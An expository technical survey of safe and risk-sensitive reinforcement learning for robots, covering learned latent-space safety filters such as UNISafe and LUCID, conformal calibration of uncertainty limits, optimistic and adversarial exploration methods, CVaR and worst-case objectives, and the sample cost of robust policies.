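Distance to a wall is an easy safety margin to write as a formula, but it is much harder to write one for spilling sweets from an open bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn such a margin from camera images. Their world model compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts the next latent state for each action. A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states are failures, and its output serves as the margin. In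 one test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. During a clumsy attempt, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The safety value was negative from step 14, when the red blocks began to tip and the robot could no longer stop them from falling.

The backup needs one modification before a program can solve it by repetition. If a vehicle can stand still, its value appears on both sides of the equation, and any number at or below its margin is a solution. A wrong initial guess might therefore never change. The usual remedy is a discounted version:

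V(z) = (1 − γ) margin(z) + γ min( margin(z), max over a of V(z′) )

This has a single solution, which approaches the original safety value as γ approaches 1. Training often starts with a lower γ, such as 0.85, and raises it to 0.9999.

### Overriding an unsafe action

A policy that only maximises the safety value might never do anything useful, so designers use it as a backup. At each step the task policy proposes an action and the world model predicts the next state. If that state's safety value is above a threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest safety value. This arrangement, called a safety filter, works with any task policy, including a person with a remote control. The threshold should be zero in theory, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 or 0.4 to allow for errors.

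In the block-lifting test, a policy trained with a penalty for falling blocks knocked one over in 36% of 50 attempts. The filter lowered this to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. Another filter estimated the discounted probability of failure instead of how close the system would come to failure. With a risk limit of 0.1, it failed in 28% of attempts. With a limit of 0.05, it failed in 22% but left the task unfinished in 70%.

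The learned world model is stochastic, and Nakamura and colleagues average the safety value over its possible next states. Their filter is therefore cautious about the agent's own future actions but risk-neutral about which next state occurs. They mention CVaR or the worst of several samples as possible replacements for the average.

### Large penalties and plausible models

Ordinary summed rewards can also keep an agent out of unsafe states if the penalty is large enough. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop. They call such a state irrecoverable, and assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a failure within H steps. After a failure, the agent gets a reward of −C at every step forever. An unsafe action can then earn at most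 the maximum reward for H steps before the penalties begin, while a safe action earns at least the minimum reward forever. The safe action is always better if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if failures follow within 10 steps, 1.7 if they can take 100, and 151 if they can take 500. The method therefore suits dangers that a short lookahead can detect. It also assumes a deterministic environment. If every action has some chance of failure, a planner with a finite penalty may accept a higher chance in exchange for more reward.

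For an uncertain model, Thomas and colleagues propose a worst-case backup over a set of predicted next states. If the set always contains the true next state, the backed-up values are never too high. In their experiments, however, they averaged over the models because this worked better than taking the minimum, which they suspect was too conservative and hampered exploration. On four simulated robots, the averaged version matched or beat several model-free safe methods on reward, with far fewer safety violations.

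Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, keep the worst case and train an opponent to find it. They assume that the true next state, apart from random noise, lies within a band around the model's prediction:

next state = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η, with each component of η between −1 and 1

Here σ is the model's uncertainty and β scales the width of the band. If the model predicts a position of 3 metres with σ = 0.1 and β = 2, the opponent can put the vehicle anywhere from 2.8 to 3.2 metres. Searching through all plausible models becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which η is the opponent's action. A backup policy trains against this opponent, and the filter then changes each proposed action as little as possible while ensuring that the backup policy can still recover.

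The opponent controls only the error in the model, while the random noise is still averaged. The safety guarantee covers a limited number of steps, because Gaussian noise will eventually push a system out of any bounded region. Curi and colleagues also sum a safety cost over time instead of taking a minimum. Good later states can then offset a violation, so the method needs a stricter threshold to compensate.

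They tested the filter on controlling the pitch of a simulated aeroplane and on a half-cheetah with a speed limit. On the aeroplane, it was the only one of four methods with no violations. On the half-cheetah, a model-based planner also had no violations, but it earned less reward than the filter. The learned backup policy mattered more on the aeroplane because an aeroplane needs active control, whereas a half-cheetah slows down if it does nothing.

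### Unfamiliar states as failures

The band around a prediction makes sense when the state consists of positions and speeds. It is harder to define for latent states, whose numbers have no obvious physical meaning. Image-based world models also make stranger errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model whose training data contained no examples of a car entering a certain dangerous area. When the model has to predict such an entry, the car teleports to a safe place in the rollout. A safety value computed from such rollouts will be far too high.

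Their method, UNISafe, counts unfamiliar transitions as failures, much as MOReL sends unknown actions to HALT:

margin = min( learned margin, κ (ε − u) )

Here u measures how unfamiliar the last transition was, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. When u exceeds ε, the margin is negative. Because the safety value takes the minimum margin over time, it is also negative in earlier states from which the agent can't avoid unfamiliar transitions.

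The program calculates u from the predictions of an ensemble of networks. It takes the entropy, a measure of spread, of their pooled prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their separate predictions. In the earlier example of two networks predicting a robot's speed, u is 0 when the networks agree, because the noise cancels out. It is 0.69 when their ranges are far apart, which is the highest value two networks can produce. The calculation uses the state and action that led to the prediction, because the predicted state often looks familiar, as the teleported car does.

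In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. These are results over 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last version had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but left far more attempts unfinished. On a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with UNISafe.

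The benefit shrinks as the data include more failures. In a test with a simulated car, when the data contained no failures, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe states was 84% for UNISafe and 50% for the simpler filter. With 500 random trajectories in the data, some of which ended in failure, both reached 97%. Unfamiliar states can also be safe, as the area outside the map was in this test. The researchers used the car's true position to exempt that area, which a robot relying on its cameras could not do.

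UNISafe still averages over the random outcomes of familiar actions. Suppose a robot has often slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and the egg sometimes flips over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. The robot's networks may agree on how likely the egg is to flip, so UNISafe treats the action as familiar, and averaging can make the action look safe even though the egg sometimes flips.

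### An adversary inside the world model

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, replace this average with a worst case. Their method, LUCID, relies on the spread of the model's predictions to represent hidden causes such as oil. An adversary shifts each predicted distribution f towards failure, and the backup becomes

V(z) = min( margin(z), max over a of min over f̃ in 𝓕(z, a) of E V(z′) ), with z′ drawn from f̃

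Two limits define the set 𝓕 of distributions f̃ that the adversary may use:

KL(f̃ ‖ f) ≤ ε_KL

probability that z′ is out of distribution ≤ α_ood

The first limit bounds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the shifted distribution from the original. Making an outcome certain when the model gives it probability p requires a divergence of log(1/p), which is 3.0 for p = 0.05. With a limit of 3, an adversary could raise the ledge's 1% chance of a fall to 77%, and the one-in-a-million lorry accident to 26%. CVaR at α = 0.05, which caps every multiplier at 20, would raise them only to 20% and 0.002%. A KL limit restricts the average logarithm of the multipliers, so a single very unlikely outcome can get a very large multiplier.

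This is dangerous in a latent space with dozens or hundreds of dimensions, where many of the states a distribution allows correspond to no possible situation. The second limit therefore excludes states unlike those in the training data. A separate network learns the density of the training states and scores each new state, which counts as out of distribution if its score exceeds a threshold ε_OOD.

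LUCID can't search through every distribution in the set. It trains a network that takes the model's prediction and outputs changes to its mean and standard deviation, or to its raw scores if the latent state is discrete. Training goes as follows:

1. Encode a recorded observation as a starting latent state.
2. Let the safety policy choose an action, let the adversary shift the world model's prediction, and draw the next state. Repeat for up to 50 steps, stopping early if the state is out of distribution.
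3. Update the estimate of the safety value using the discounted backup.
4. Update the adversary to lower that value, with a penalty if it exceeds either limit.
5. Update the safety policy to raise the value, but less often than the adversary, so that the adversary can keep up.

RAMBO and ROMBRL also train an adversary, but they alter the world model's parameters, while LUCID leaves the model fixed. LUCID also keeps UNISafe's penalty for unfamiliar transitions, so its filter guards against model errors on those transitions as well as unfavourable random outcomes.

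Seo and Bajcsy prove that the resulting value never overstates a policy's safety if the set contains the true dynamics and the program solves the problem exactly. Neither condition is certain in practice. The limits are enforced through soft penalties, so the adversary can exceed them, and its training may not find the worst case. The method also needs a model that outputs an explicit probability distribution, which rules out deterministic models and the diffusion models common in video generation.

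### Setting the limits with conformal prediction

The designer still has to choose ε_KL and ε_OOD. LUCID sets both by conformal prediction, a statistical method for finding a threshold that new data will rarely exceed. For the KL radius, it uses trajectories held back from training:

1. At each step, calculate the KL divergence between the latent state encoded from the real next observation and the model's prediction.
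2. Record the largest divergence in each trajectory as that trajectory's score.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and sort the N scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set the radius to the score in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 1,000 trajectories and α = 0.01, as in the simulated car experiments, the radius is the 991st smallest score. A new trajectory's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks among the old ones, so with probability at least 991/1001, or 99%, it won't exceed the radius. This holds for any distribution of scores. It also holds for an inaccurate model, whose high scores produce a large radius.

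The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new trajectories is equally likely. Independent trajectories from the same robot, policy and environment are exchangeable. LUCID scores whole trajectories because the steps within one aren't exchangeable, since each depends on the last. The assumption fails if all the calibration data come from dry spatulas and the robot then uses an oily one, or if a new policy visits different states.

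The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 50 trajectories and α = 0.05, the true coverage typically varies by about 3 percentage points from one set to another. An error rate of 1% needs at least 99 trajectories, because with fewer, the rank given by the formula exceeds the number of scores.

LUCID sets ε_OOD in the same way, using the scores from its density network. This ensures that the test rarely rejects a realistic state, but it may miss unrealistic ones because the calibration data contain none.

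### A car with a known answer

Seo and Bajcsy first tested LUCID on a simulated car that has to avoid a circular obstacle. The car moves at 1 metre per second, and at each step an unseen disturbance changes its velocity by up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis. The world model learns from images, but the researchers know the true dynamics and can calculate on a grid which states are really unsafe. They trained filters that differ only in how they treat the model's randomness, then ran each on 1,000 action sequences, half of which would end in a collision under the worst disturbance:

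| Filter | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 17.5% | 0.5% | 19.7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 8.7% | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Worst of ten samples | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| LUCID | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

LUCID has the lowest failure rate and rarely gives false alarms. Taking the worst of ten samples detects more of the unsafe states but leads to more collisions. A filter must also choose a good evasive action, and ten random samples may not reliably show which action is safest because they can miss rare outcomes.

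In a second test, the disturbance randomly reversed the steering, so each action had two possible results. Ten samples will almost always include both. As one would expect, using the worst of ten samples classified states as accurately as LUCID did, but its failure rate was still higher (6.1% compared with 3.8%).

The CVaR results are less informative about CVaR itself. An exact CVaR can never be higher than the average, so a CVaR filter should recognise every unsafe state that the average filter recognises. But in the steering test, the filter with α = 0.5 missed 16.3% of unsafe states, compared with 13.0% for the average filter. Errors in learning the CVaR must therefore have outweighed the extra caution, and a better implementation might come closer to LUCID.

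### Which outcomes count as plausible

Seo and Bajcsy then changed the adversary's limits and kept everything else the same:

| Adversary's limits | Position: unsafe called safe | Position: safe called unsafe | Steering: unsafe called safe | Steering: safe called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 6.6% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| No out-of-distribution limit | 0.0% | 75.9% | 0.1% | 38.1% |
| Half the KL radius | 27.1% | 0.1% | 13.6% | 1.1% |
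| Double the KL radius | 0.7% | 73.3% | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| Ordinary distance instead of KL | 25.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 79.0% |

Without the out-of-distribution limit, the adversary can make the model predict that the car jumps into the obstacle from almost anywhere, so the filter labels 76% of safe states unsafe when the disturbance affects position. Halving the radius excludes disturbances that actually occur, and the filter misses over a quarter of the unsafe states. Doubling it is nearly as harmful as removing the limit. A limit based on ordinary latent-space distance, calibrated the same way, is too strict in one test and too loose in the other, which suggests that this distance bears little relation to what the car can do.

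The choice of which outcomes count as plausible therefore matters as much as the choice between an average, a percentile and a worst case. In the position test, the average filter classified 83% of states correctly, averaged over safe and unsafe states, and LUCID classified 96% correctly. A worst-case filter with double the radius classified 63% correctly, so optimising the worst case over the wrong set of outcomes was less accurate than ignoring risk.

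As a further check, Seo and Bajcsy trained the adversary to help the car. In the steering test, the most helpful disturbance never reverses the steering, so the correct safety value is that of an ordinary car. LUCID classified 97% of states correctly by the same measure. Without the out-of-distribution limit, the helpful adversary exploited the model's errors, as the unrestricted hostile one had. The model then predicted impossible escapes, and the filter classified 32% of unsafe states as safe.

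### Pouring blocks and serving eggs

The next test used a simulated robot arm, which had to tilt one block so that a second block slid off it onto a third. The mass, friction and bounciness of the sliding block varied between attempts, and the robot could not observe them. Each filter protected two task policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitation, for 2,000 attempts each. Attempts that neither succeeded nor failed ran out of time.

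| Filter | Reinforcement learning: success | Reinforcement learning: failure | Imitation: success | Imitation: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Average | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| Worst of several samples | 46% | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 39% | 48% | 13% | 19% |
| Adversary without out-of-distribution limit | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |

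With the imitation policy, two filters failed less often than LUCID. The CVaR filter failed in 19% of attempts but succeeded in only 13%, and the filter whose adversary had no out-of-distribution limit failed in 11% and succeeded in none. A robot that rarely pours will rarely spill, so a failure rate means little without the success rate. When Seo and Bajcsy fixed the physics, leaving only the uncertainty from the camera images and the learned model, the filter with the unrestricted adversary had failure and success rates of 0% with both policies, while LUCID succeeded in 81% and 66% of attempts.

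LUCID also avoids some failures by leaving the task unfinished. The researchers replayed 100 successful human demonstrations, each under 20 settings of the physics. Without a filter, 10 of them avoided failure under every setting, compared with 77 with LUCID. The overall failure rate fell from 47% to 11%, but the success rate rose only from 33% to 34%, so most of the prevented failures became unfinished attempts. The two task policies benefited more, probably because a recording can't adapt after the filter changes one of its actions.

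In a hardware test, a Franka arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping it or turning it over. Different kinds of tape on the spatula, or no tape, simulated different amounts of oil. The world model was trained on 900 human-controlled attempts, and another 50 were used for calibration. As a safety filter, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The filter based on averages prevented failures on only some surfaces.

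LUCID's adversary can also help a robot choose between plans. The task policy proposes eight short sequences of actions, the world model predicts the outcome of each under the adversary's disturbances, and the robot executes the sequence with the best predicted outcome. This raised the success rate from 35% (7 of 20 trials) to 70% (14 of 20), though with so few trials the true size of the improvement is uncertain. Choosing by the model's predictions without the disturbances brought no improvement, because risky sequences looked fine in them. When the adversary had no out-of-distribution limit, the model predicted failures even after safe sequences, so the scores did little to separate good plans from bad ones.

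## Caution, exploration and the amount of data needed

An agent that collects its own data learns mostly about the actions it takes, so pessimism can keep it from learning about the actions it avoids. Suppose a robot knows that the road is worth 5.8 and has crossed the ledge 20 times without a fall. By Hoeffding's inequality, at 95% confidence, the chance of a fall could still be as high as 0.27, so the ledge could be worth anything from −20 to 10. A robot that plans for the worst plausible model takes the road. Driving on the road produces no data about the ledge, so the range stays the same and the robot takes the road on every later trip. If the true chance of a fall is 0.01, the ledge is worth 8.9, and the robot gives up 3.1 per trip for as long as it operates. It would choose the ledge only after about 1,900 crossings with falls at the true rate, which it never makes.

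The standard remedy is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which ranks each action by the highest value consistent with the data. The ledge then scores 10, so the robot crosses it. If that estimate is right, the robot gets a good reward, and if it is too high, data from further crossings lower it. A pessimistic agent, by contrast, avoids actions whose value it underestimates, so it doesn't collect the data that would correct the error.

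But correcting an optimistic error can take many failures. If the true chance of a fall were 0.1, the ledge would be worth −1, and the optimistic robot would need about 390 crossings, with about 39 falls, before its highest plausible value for the ledge dropped below 5.8. In terms of regret, these falls are a one-off loss that a robot can make up for over a long working life, but not if it breaks at its first fall.

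### Letting the agent choose the dynamics

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, trace optimistic exploration through two algorithms for small, discrete environments. R-Max (2003) is optimistic about rewards, and its regret over T episodes grows as T^(2/3). UCRL (2010) is optimistic about transition probabilities, and its regret grows as √T, the best possible rate. At that rate, total regret grows only tenfold when the number of episodes grows a hundredfold.

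UCRL looks for the policy and the plausible model that together give the highest return:

max over π of max over P in 𝒫 of E[G | π, P]

This is the robust MDP with its minimum over models replaced by a maximum. With continuous states, the search over models is intractable in general. H-UCRL (hallucinated UCRL), developed by Curi and colleagues, makes it practical by using the band of plausible next states from the section on safety filters, where η sets where in the band the next state falls. In the safety filter an opponent chooses η to cause a failure, whereas in H-UCRL the agent chooses it, as if it were an extra set of controls. If the band runs from 2.8 to 3.2 metres, the agent may plan as though it will land at 3.2. An ordinary planner can then handle the problem with a larger action space. The robot executes only the real actions, and the transitions it records narrow the band.

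*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes a simpler implementation, which draws several random values of η at each step and keeps the next state with the highest reward. This avoids training a policy for η, but it uses only the immediate reward, so it gives little guidance when rewards are rare.

Curi and colleagues tested H-UCRL on swinging up a pendulum, with a reward only near the top and a penalty for using the motor. Without the penalty, all the methods they compared solved the task. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an agent that maximised the average over its uncertainty succeeded only sometimes. With a weight of 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded, while the averaging agent left the pendulum hanging. The averaging agent was risk-neutral, but it still favoured doing nothing because a swing-up looked unlikely to work and the motor penalty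 was certain. Risk aversion would presumably strengthen this preference.

Exploration made no difference on a simulated robot arm with smooth rewards. When the arm was rewarded only near the goal, H-UCRL did better than the alternatives, especially when the penalty on actions was high. H-UCRL also learned faster on half-cheetah, even without a penalty on actions.

Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn model per episode, did worse than H-UCRL. Curi and colleagues suspect that an ensemble of five networks is too small to sample from. One network's predictions may be optimistic for the beginning of a manoeuvre and another's for the end, but an agent that follows a single network can use only one of the two. H-UCRL can combine the favourable errors from every step, just as a rectangular adversary combines the unfavourable ones.

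This freedom weakens the guarantee. For Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give an uncertainty with each prediction, Curi and colleagues prove that average regret per episode approaches zero. But their bound on regret contains a factor raised to the power of the episode length. If the factor is 2, an episode length of 20 steps multiplies the bound by about a million.

### Optimistic about ignorance, pessimistic about disturbances

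An agent can be optimistic about what it doesn't know and still prepare for bad conditions. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that has to learn to brake on any surface. Their method, RH-UCRL, adds an adversary with its own actions, such as changing the friction of the road. The dynamics depend on the actions of both players, and the agent has to learn them. For an agent policy π and an adversary policy π̄, RH-UCRL calculates two values:

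J_opt(π, π̄) = max over η of E[G | π, π̄, η]

J_pess(π, π̄) = min over η of E[G | π, π̄, η]

These are the highest and lowest average returns that the data still allow. In each episode, the agent chooses the policy with the highest optimistic value against its worst adversary, and the adversary then chooses the response with the lowest pessimistic value:

π_t = the policy that maximises [ min over π̄ of J_opt(π, π̄) ]

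π̄_t = the adversary policy that minimises J_pess(π_t, π̄)

Suppose the car has a familiar braking method that returns 5 on ice and more on a dry road. A new method could return anything from −10 to 9 on ice, and from 7 to 10 on a dry road. Under the optimistic estimates, the new method returns 9 on the worst surface, which is more than 5, so the car tries it. The adversary picks ice because the lowest possible return there is −10, compared with 7 on a dry road, and the trial shows how the new method performs on ice. A car that was also pessimistic about the dynamics would score the new method at −10 and never try it.

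RH-UCRL explores using optimistic value estimates, but when training ends it returns the policy that had the highest pessimistic value against its adversary. Curi and colleagues prove that this policy comes within any chosen distance of the best robust policy after enough episodes, if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable and the model is easy enough to learn. The bound again grows exponentially with episode length. The method also requires the adversary to act in the real environment during training, so a car learning to handle ice would have to be driven on ice.

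The experiments compared RH-UCRL with other algorithms on six simulated robots. After 200 episodes of training, each policy was frozen and a new adversary was trained against it for another 200. No algorithm had the highest average return on every robot, but RH-UCRL clearly had the best worst-case returns. When the task was to keep a pendulum upright, only RH-UCRL's policy withstood the new adversary. Two established robust methods often did badly, although they trained for 1,000 episodes instead of 200.

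Removing parts of the method showed that both players needed to explore. In one version, the adversary used average predictions instead of pessimistic ones. When it controlled the pendulum's mass, it soon settled on a small mass and never changed it, so the agent learned to balance only a light pendulum. Exploration mattered less when the adversary shared the agent's motors, possibly because its interference already produced varied data.

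In many of the tests, RH-UCRL also matched or beat H-UCRL on average return, so preparing for an adversary need not reduce ordinary performance. Curi and colleagues think the adversary helps the agent explore. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) also combines optimistic learning with an adversary, for tasks with constraints.

### Optimistic estimates of a bad percentile

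*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) uses optimism to learn a policy with a high static CVaR. The agent has no dynamics model and learns the distribution of returns for each state and action. It then moves a probability of c/√n from the worst outcomes to the highest possible return, where n is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state and c sets the degree of optimism.

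Take the ledge at α = 0.05, with c = 0.1 and a highest possible return of 10. After 100 crossings with one fall, the program moves a probability of 0.1/10 = 0.01, which removes the fall from the distribution entirely. The optimistic CVaR is 10, so the robot continues to cross. After 400 crossings with four falls, it moves only 0.005. Half of the fall's probability remains, and the optimistic CVaR is

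(0.005 × (−100) + 0.045 × 10) / 0.05 = −1

If the robot already has the road's correct CVaR of 4, it now takes the road, following a cautious policy that it learned by taking risks.

Keramati and colleagues prove that, with a large enough c, the estimates for a fixed policy are optimistic at every risk level in a finite environment. They have no such result for finding the best policy. In simulations of machine replacement, HIV treatment and diabetes treatment, their agent generally reached a good CVaR at α = 0.25 much faster than agents that explored by sometimes acting at random. For diabetes, they tuned the settings on one simulated patient and tested them on three others.

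### Why a smaller α needs more data

The cost of learning is easier to analyse for iterated CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step. Du, Wang and Huang calculate it in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from data, applies the CVaR backup, and adds an exploration bonus:

bonus = (H/α) √(L/n)

H is the number of steps in an episode, n is the number of visits to the state and action, and L is a logarithmic term. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The factor 1/α appears because CVaR can multiply an error in an estimated probability by up to 1/α. At α = 0.05 the bonus is 20 times as large as at α = 1. The bonus shrinks as 1/√n, so the agent needs 400 times as many visits to reduce it to its size at α = 1.

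The bound on regret over K episodes grows as √K, like UCRL's, but it also contains the factor

(1/α) × min( 1/√w_min, 1/√(α^(H−1)) )

Here w_min is the lowest nonzero probability with which any policy visits any state. With α = 0.1 and five steps, α^(H−1) is 1/10,000, so the factor can be as large as 10 × 100 = 1,000. If w_min is at least 0.01, the factor is at most 10 × 10 = 100. The bound on the number of episodes needed to identify a nearly optimal policy contains the square of this factor, which could be as large as a million in the first case.

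Iterated CVaR can give rare states weight far out of proportion to their frequency. When the objective is the average return, a mistake in a state that the agent rarely reaches usually has little effect. Du and colleagues construct a chain of states in which such a mistake matters much more under iterated CVaR. At each step the agent moves further down the chain with probability μ, and otherwise usually escapes to a good state. The only choice that matters comes at the end of the chain. If μ is 0.2 and the last state is four moves away, the agent reaches it with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or about once in 625 episodes. At α = 0.1, though, each backup averages only the worst tenth of outcomes, and all of these are moves down the chain. The value of the first state therefore depends heavily on an action that the agent can rarely practise.

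Du and colleagues use this chain to prove that every algorithm's regret must grow with 1/√w_min in some environments. The slow learning therefore comes from the objective, and a better algorithm can't remove it. In a small simulated environment, their algorithm had much lower regret than two others, one designed for average returns and one for the exponential criterion. The comparison favours their method because it measures regret by iterated CVaR, which neither of the others optimises.

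### The worst path and its constant regret

These bounds become infinite as α approaches 0, where iterated CVaR turns into the worst case. Du and colleagues prove that the worst case can still be learned in Worst Path RL. Their algorithm, MaxWP, has a total regret below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of episodes.

MaxWP records which next states have followed each action, backs up the lowest value among them, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. It needs no exploration bonus because the lowest value seen so far may be too high but never too low, which makes the estimates optimistic. If the agent overestimates an action, it keeps taking that action until it sees the worse outcome it had missed.

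Suppose the robot has seen both outcomes on the road, whose worst return is 4. It has not yet seen a fall from the ledge, so it estimates the ledge's worst return as 10 and crosses it. The first fall comes after 100 crossings on average. The estimate then drops to −100, and the robot takes the road on every later trip. Its expected regret stays below about 100 × 104 = 10,400, however many trips it makes.

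The two results are compatible because calculating a CVaR requires different knowledge from calculating a minimum. For a CVaR, the agent has to estimate how likely each bad outcome is. The error in these estimates shrinks only as 1/√n, so the agent may continue to make small mistakes. A minimum depends only on which outcomes are possible, and the agent knows for certain that an outcome is possible once it has observed it.

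In any fixed environment, iterated CVaR also equals the worst case once α is below the smallest transition probability, so a bound that grows with 1/α becomes far too high. The proof that small α can make learning hard uses a different environment for each α. The agent has to find the best action in the last state of the chain, where a bad outcome has probability α under every other action and a slightly lower probability under the best one.

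The bound for MaxWP is constant but can still be enormous, because it is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest outcome the agent has to discover. If the road includes the one-in-a-million lorry accident, whose outcome is −1000, the ledge has the best worst case. After its first fall, MaxWP would take the road for about a million trips before the accident happened. Each trip has a regret of 900, so the total regret is about 900 million.

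Du and colleagues also found no way to certify that the current policy is correct. An algorithm estimating an average can stop when its confidence interval is narrow enough, but a minimum has no such interval, because one unseen outcome can lower it by any amount. The earlier rule of about 3/p samples gives a stopping point only if the designer knows that no possible outcome has a probability below p. Otherwise, the number of mistakes is finite, but nobody can tell whether there are more to come.

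### Whether robust policies need more data

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a robust MDP, which has an uncertainty set around the true environment, takes more data to solve than an ordinary one. They assume a simulator that can produce any number of transitions from any state and action. Their method estimates the transition probabilities, puts an uncertainty set around the estimate, and solves the robust Bellman equation.

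The answer depends on how the designer measures distance between distributions. Total variation is half the L1 distance, so a limit of σ lets the adversary move a probability of σ to the worst next state. The χ² divergence instead measures relative changes:

χ² = Σ p(s′) (1 − q(s′)/p(s′))²

where p is the original distribution and q the adversary's. To come within ε of the best possible value, with S states and A actions, the number of samples is as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

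| Objective | Samples |
|---|---|
| Average return | S A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) |
| Worst case, total variation up to σ | S A / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε²) |
| Worst case, χ² up to σ (sufficient) | S A (1 + σ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) |

Under total variation, learning a robust policy never takes more samples than learning an ordinary one, and with γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 it takes about a tenth as many. It takes fewer because the adversary can push the agent into the worst state from anywhere, which brings the values of all states closer together, and errors in the transition probabilities matter less when the states have similar values. Shi and colleagues show that the range of values in this example is at most about 10, whereas it can reach 100 without an adversary.

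Under χ², the robust policy can need far more. With γ = 0.99 and σ around 1, it needs about 100 times as many samples as an ordinary policy, and Shi and colleagues prove that no method can do much better at that size. The ledge suggests why. These are the highest fall probabilities that each adversary could choose for different estimates:

| Estimated chance of a fall | Total variation, σ = 0.1 | χ², σ = 1 |
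|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.109 |

If the estimated probability of a fall is 0.005 when the true probability is 0.01, the error in the worst-case probability is 0.005 under total variation but 0.034 under χ². χ² magnifies the error because it measures distance relative to a small probability. If the data contain no falls, the χ² adversary can't give them any probability.

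These results leave out exploration, because the simulator can start anywhere. An agent in the real environment may be unable to reach the states that matter. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) proves that robust learning can then be impossible. In its example, the real environment always keeps the agent in a good state, but the adversary can move it to a bad one. The agent never visits the bad state during training, so it can't learn what to do there, and every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. An adversary that can only reweight outcomes would not create this problem, but a policy trained against it would be equally unprepared for the bad state.

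### The harm done while learning

None of these counts of episodes or samples says how many people or robots come to harm along the way. An agent can learn quickly by taking great risks, and a harmless agent can take so few that it learns nothing. Keramati and colleagues recommend their method only where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. Even so, learning faster reduced the harm in their diabetes simulations. These are the shares of training episodes in which a patient had dangerously high or low blood sugar:

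| Simulated patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The optimistic agent found a safe policy sooner and so used a dangerous one for fewer episodes. Part of the difference may be because the comparison agent sometimes chose insulin doses at random. The optimistic method does not limit the harm in any particular episode.

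Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do impose such a limit, on the average cost of each policy that the agent tries. Their method, SBSRL, draws M possible models of the dynamics before learning begins. In every episode, it chooses the policy with the highest average return under its best single estimate of the dynamics, subject to two constraints:

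average cost ≤ d − Δ under every one of the M models

total model uncertainty along the predicted path ≥ a threshold

Here d is the real limit on cost and Δ is a safety margin. The first constraint makes the agent pessimistic about safety, and the second makes it explore only when the policy with the highest return would not produce enough information. Many other methods instead add a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, and the size of that bonus has to be tuned. As data arrive, SBSRL clips each model to the range still consistent with the data, so the safety constraint gradually becomes less strict. Learning stops when no safe policy is uncertain enough to satisfy the second constraint.

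Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent tries has a true average cost within the limit. The agent also stops after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. That policy is nearly optimal only among those the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones, so the agent never finds a better policy if every path to it includes policies that break the limit. SBSRL is cautious about errors in its model but risk-neutral about chance. Its limit applies to average cost, so an unlucky episode can exceed it.

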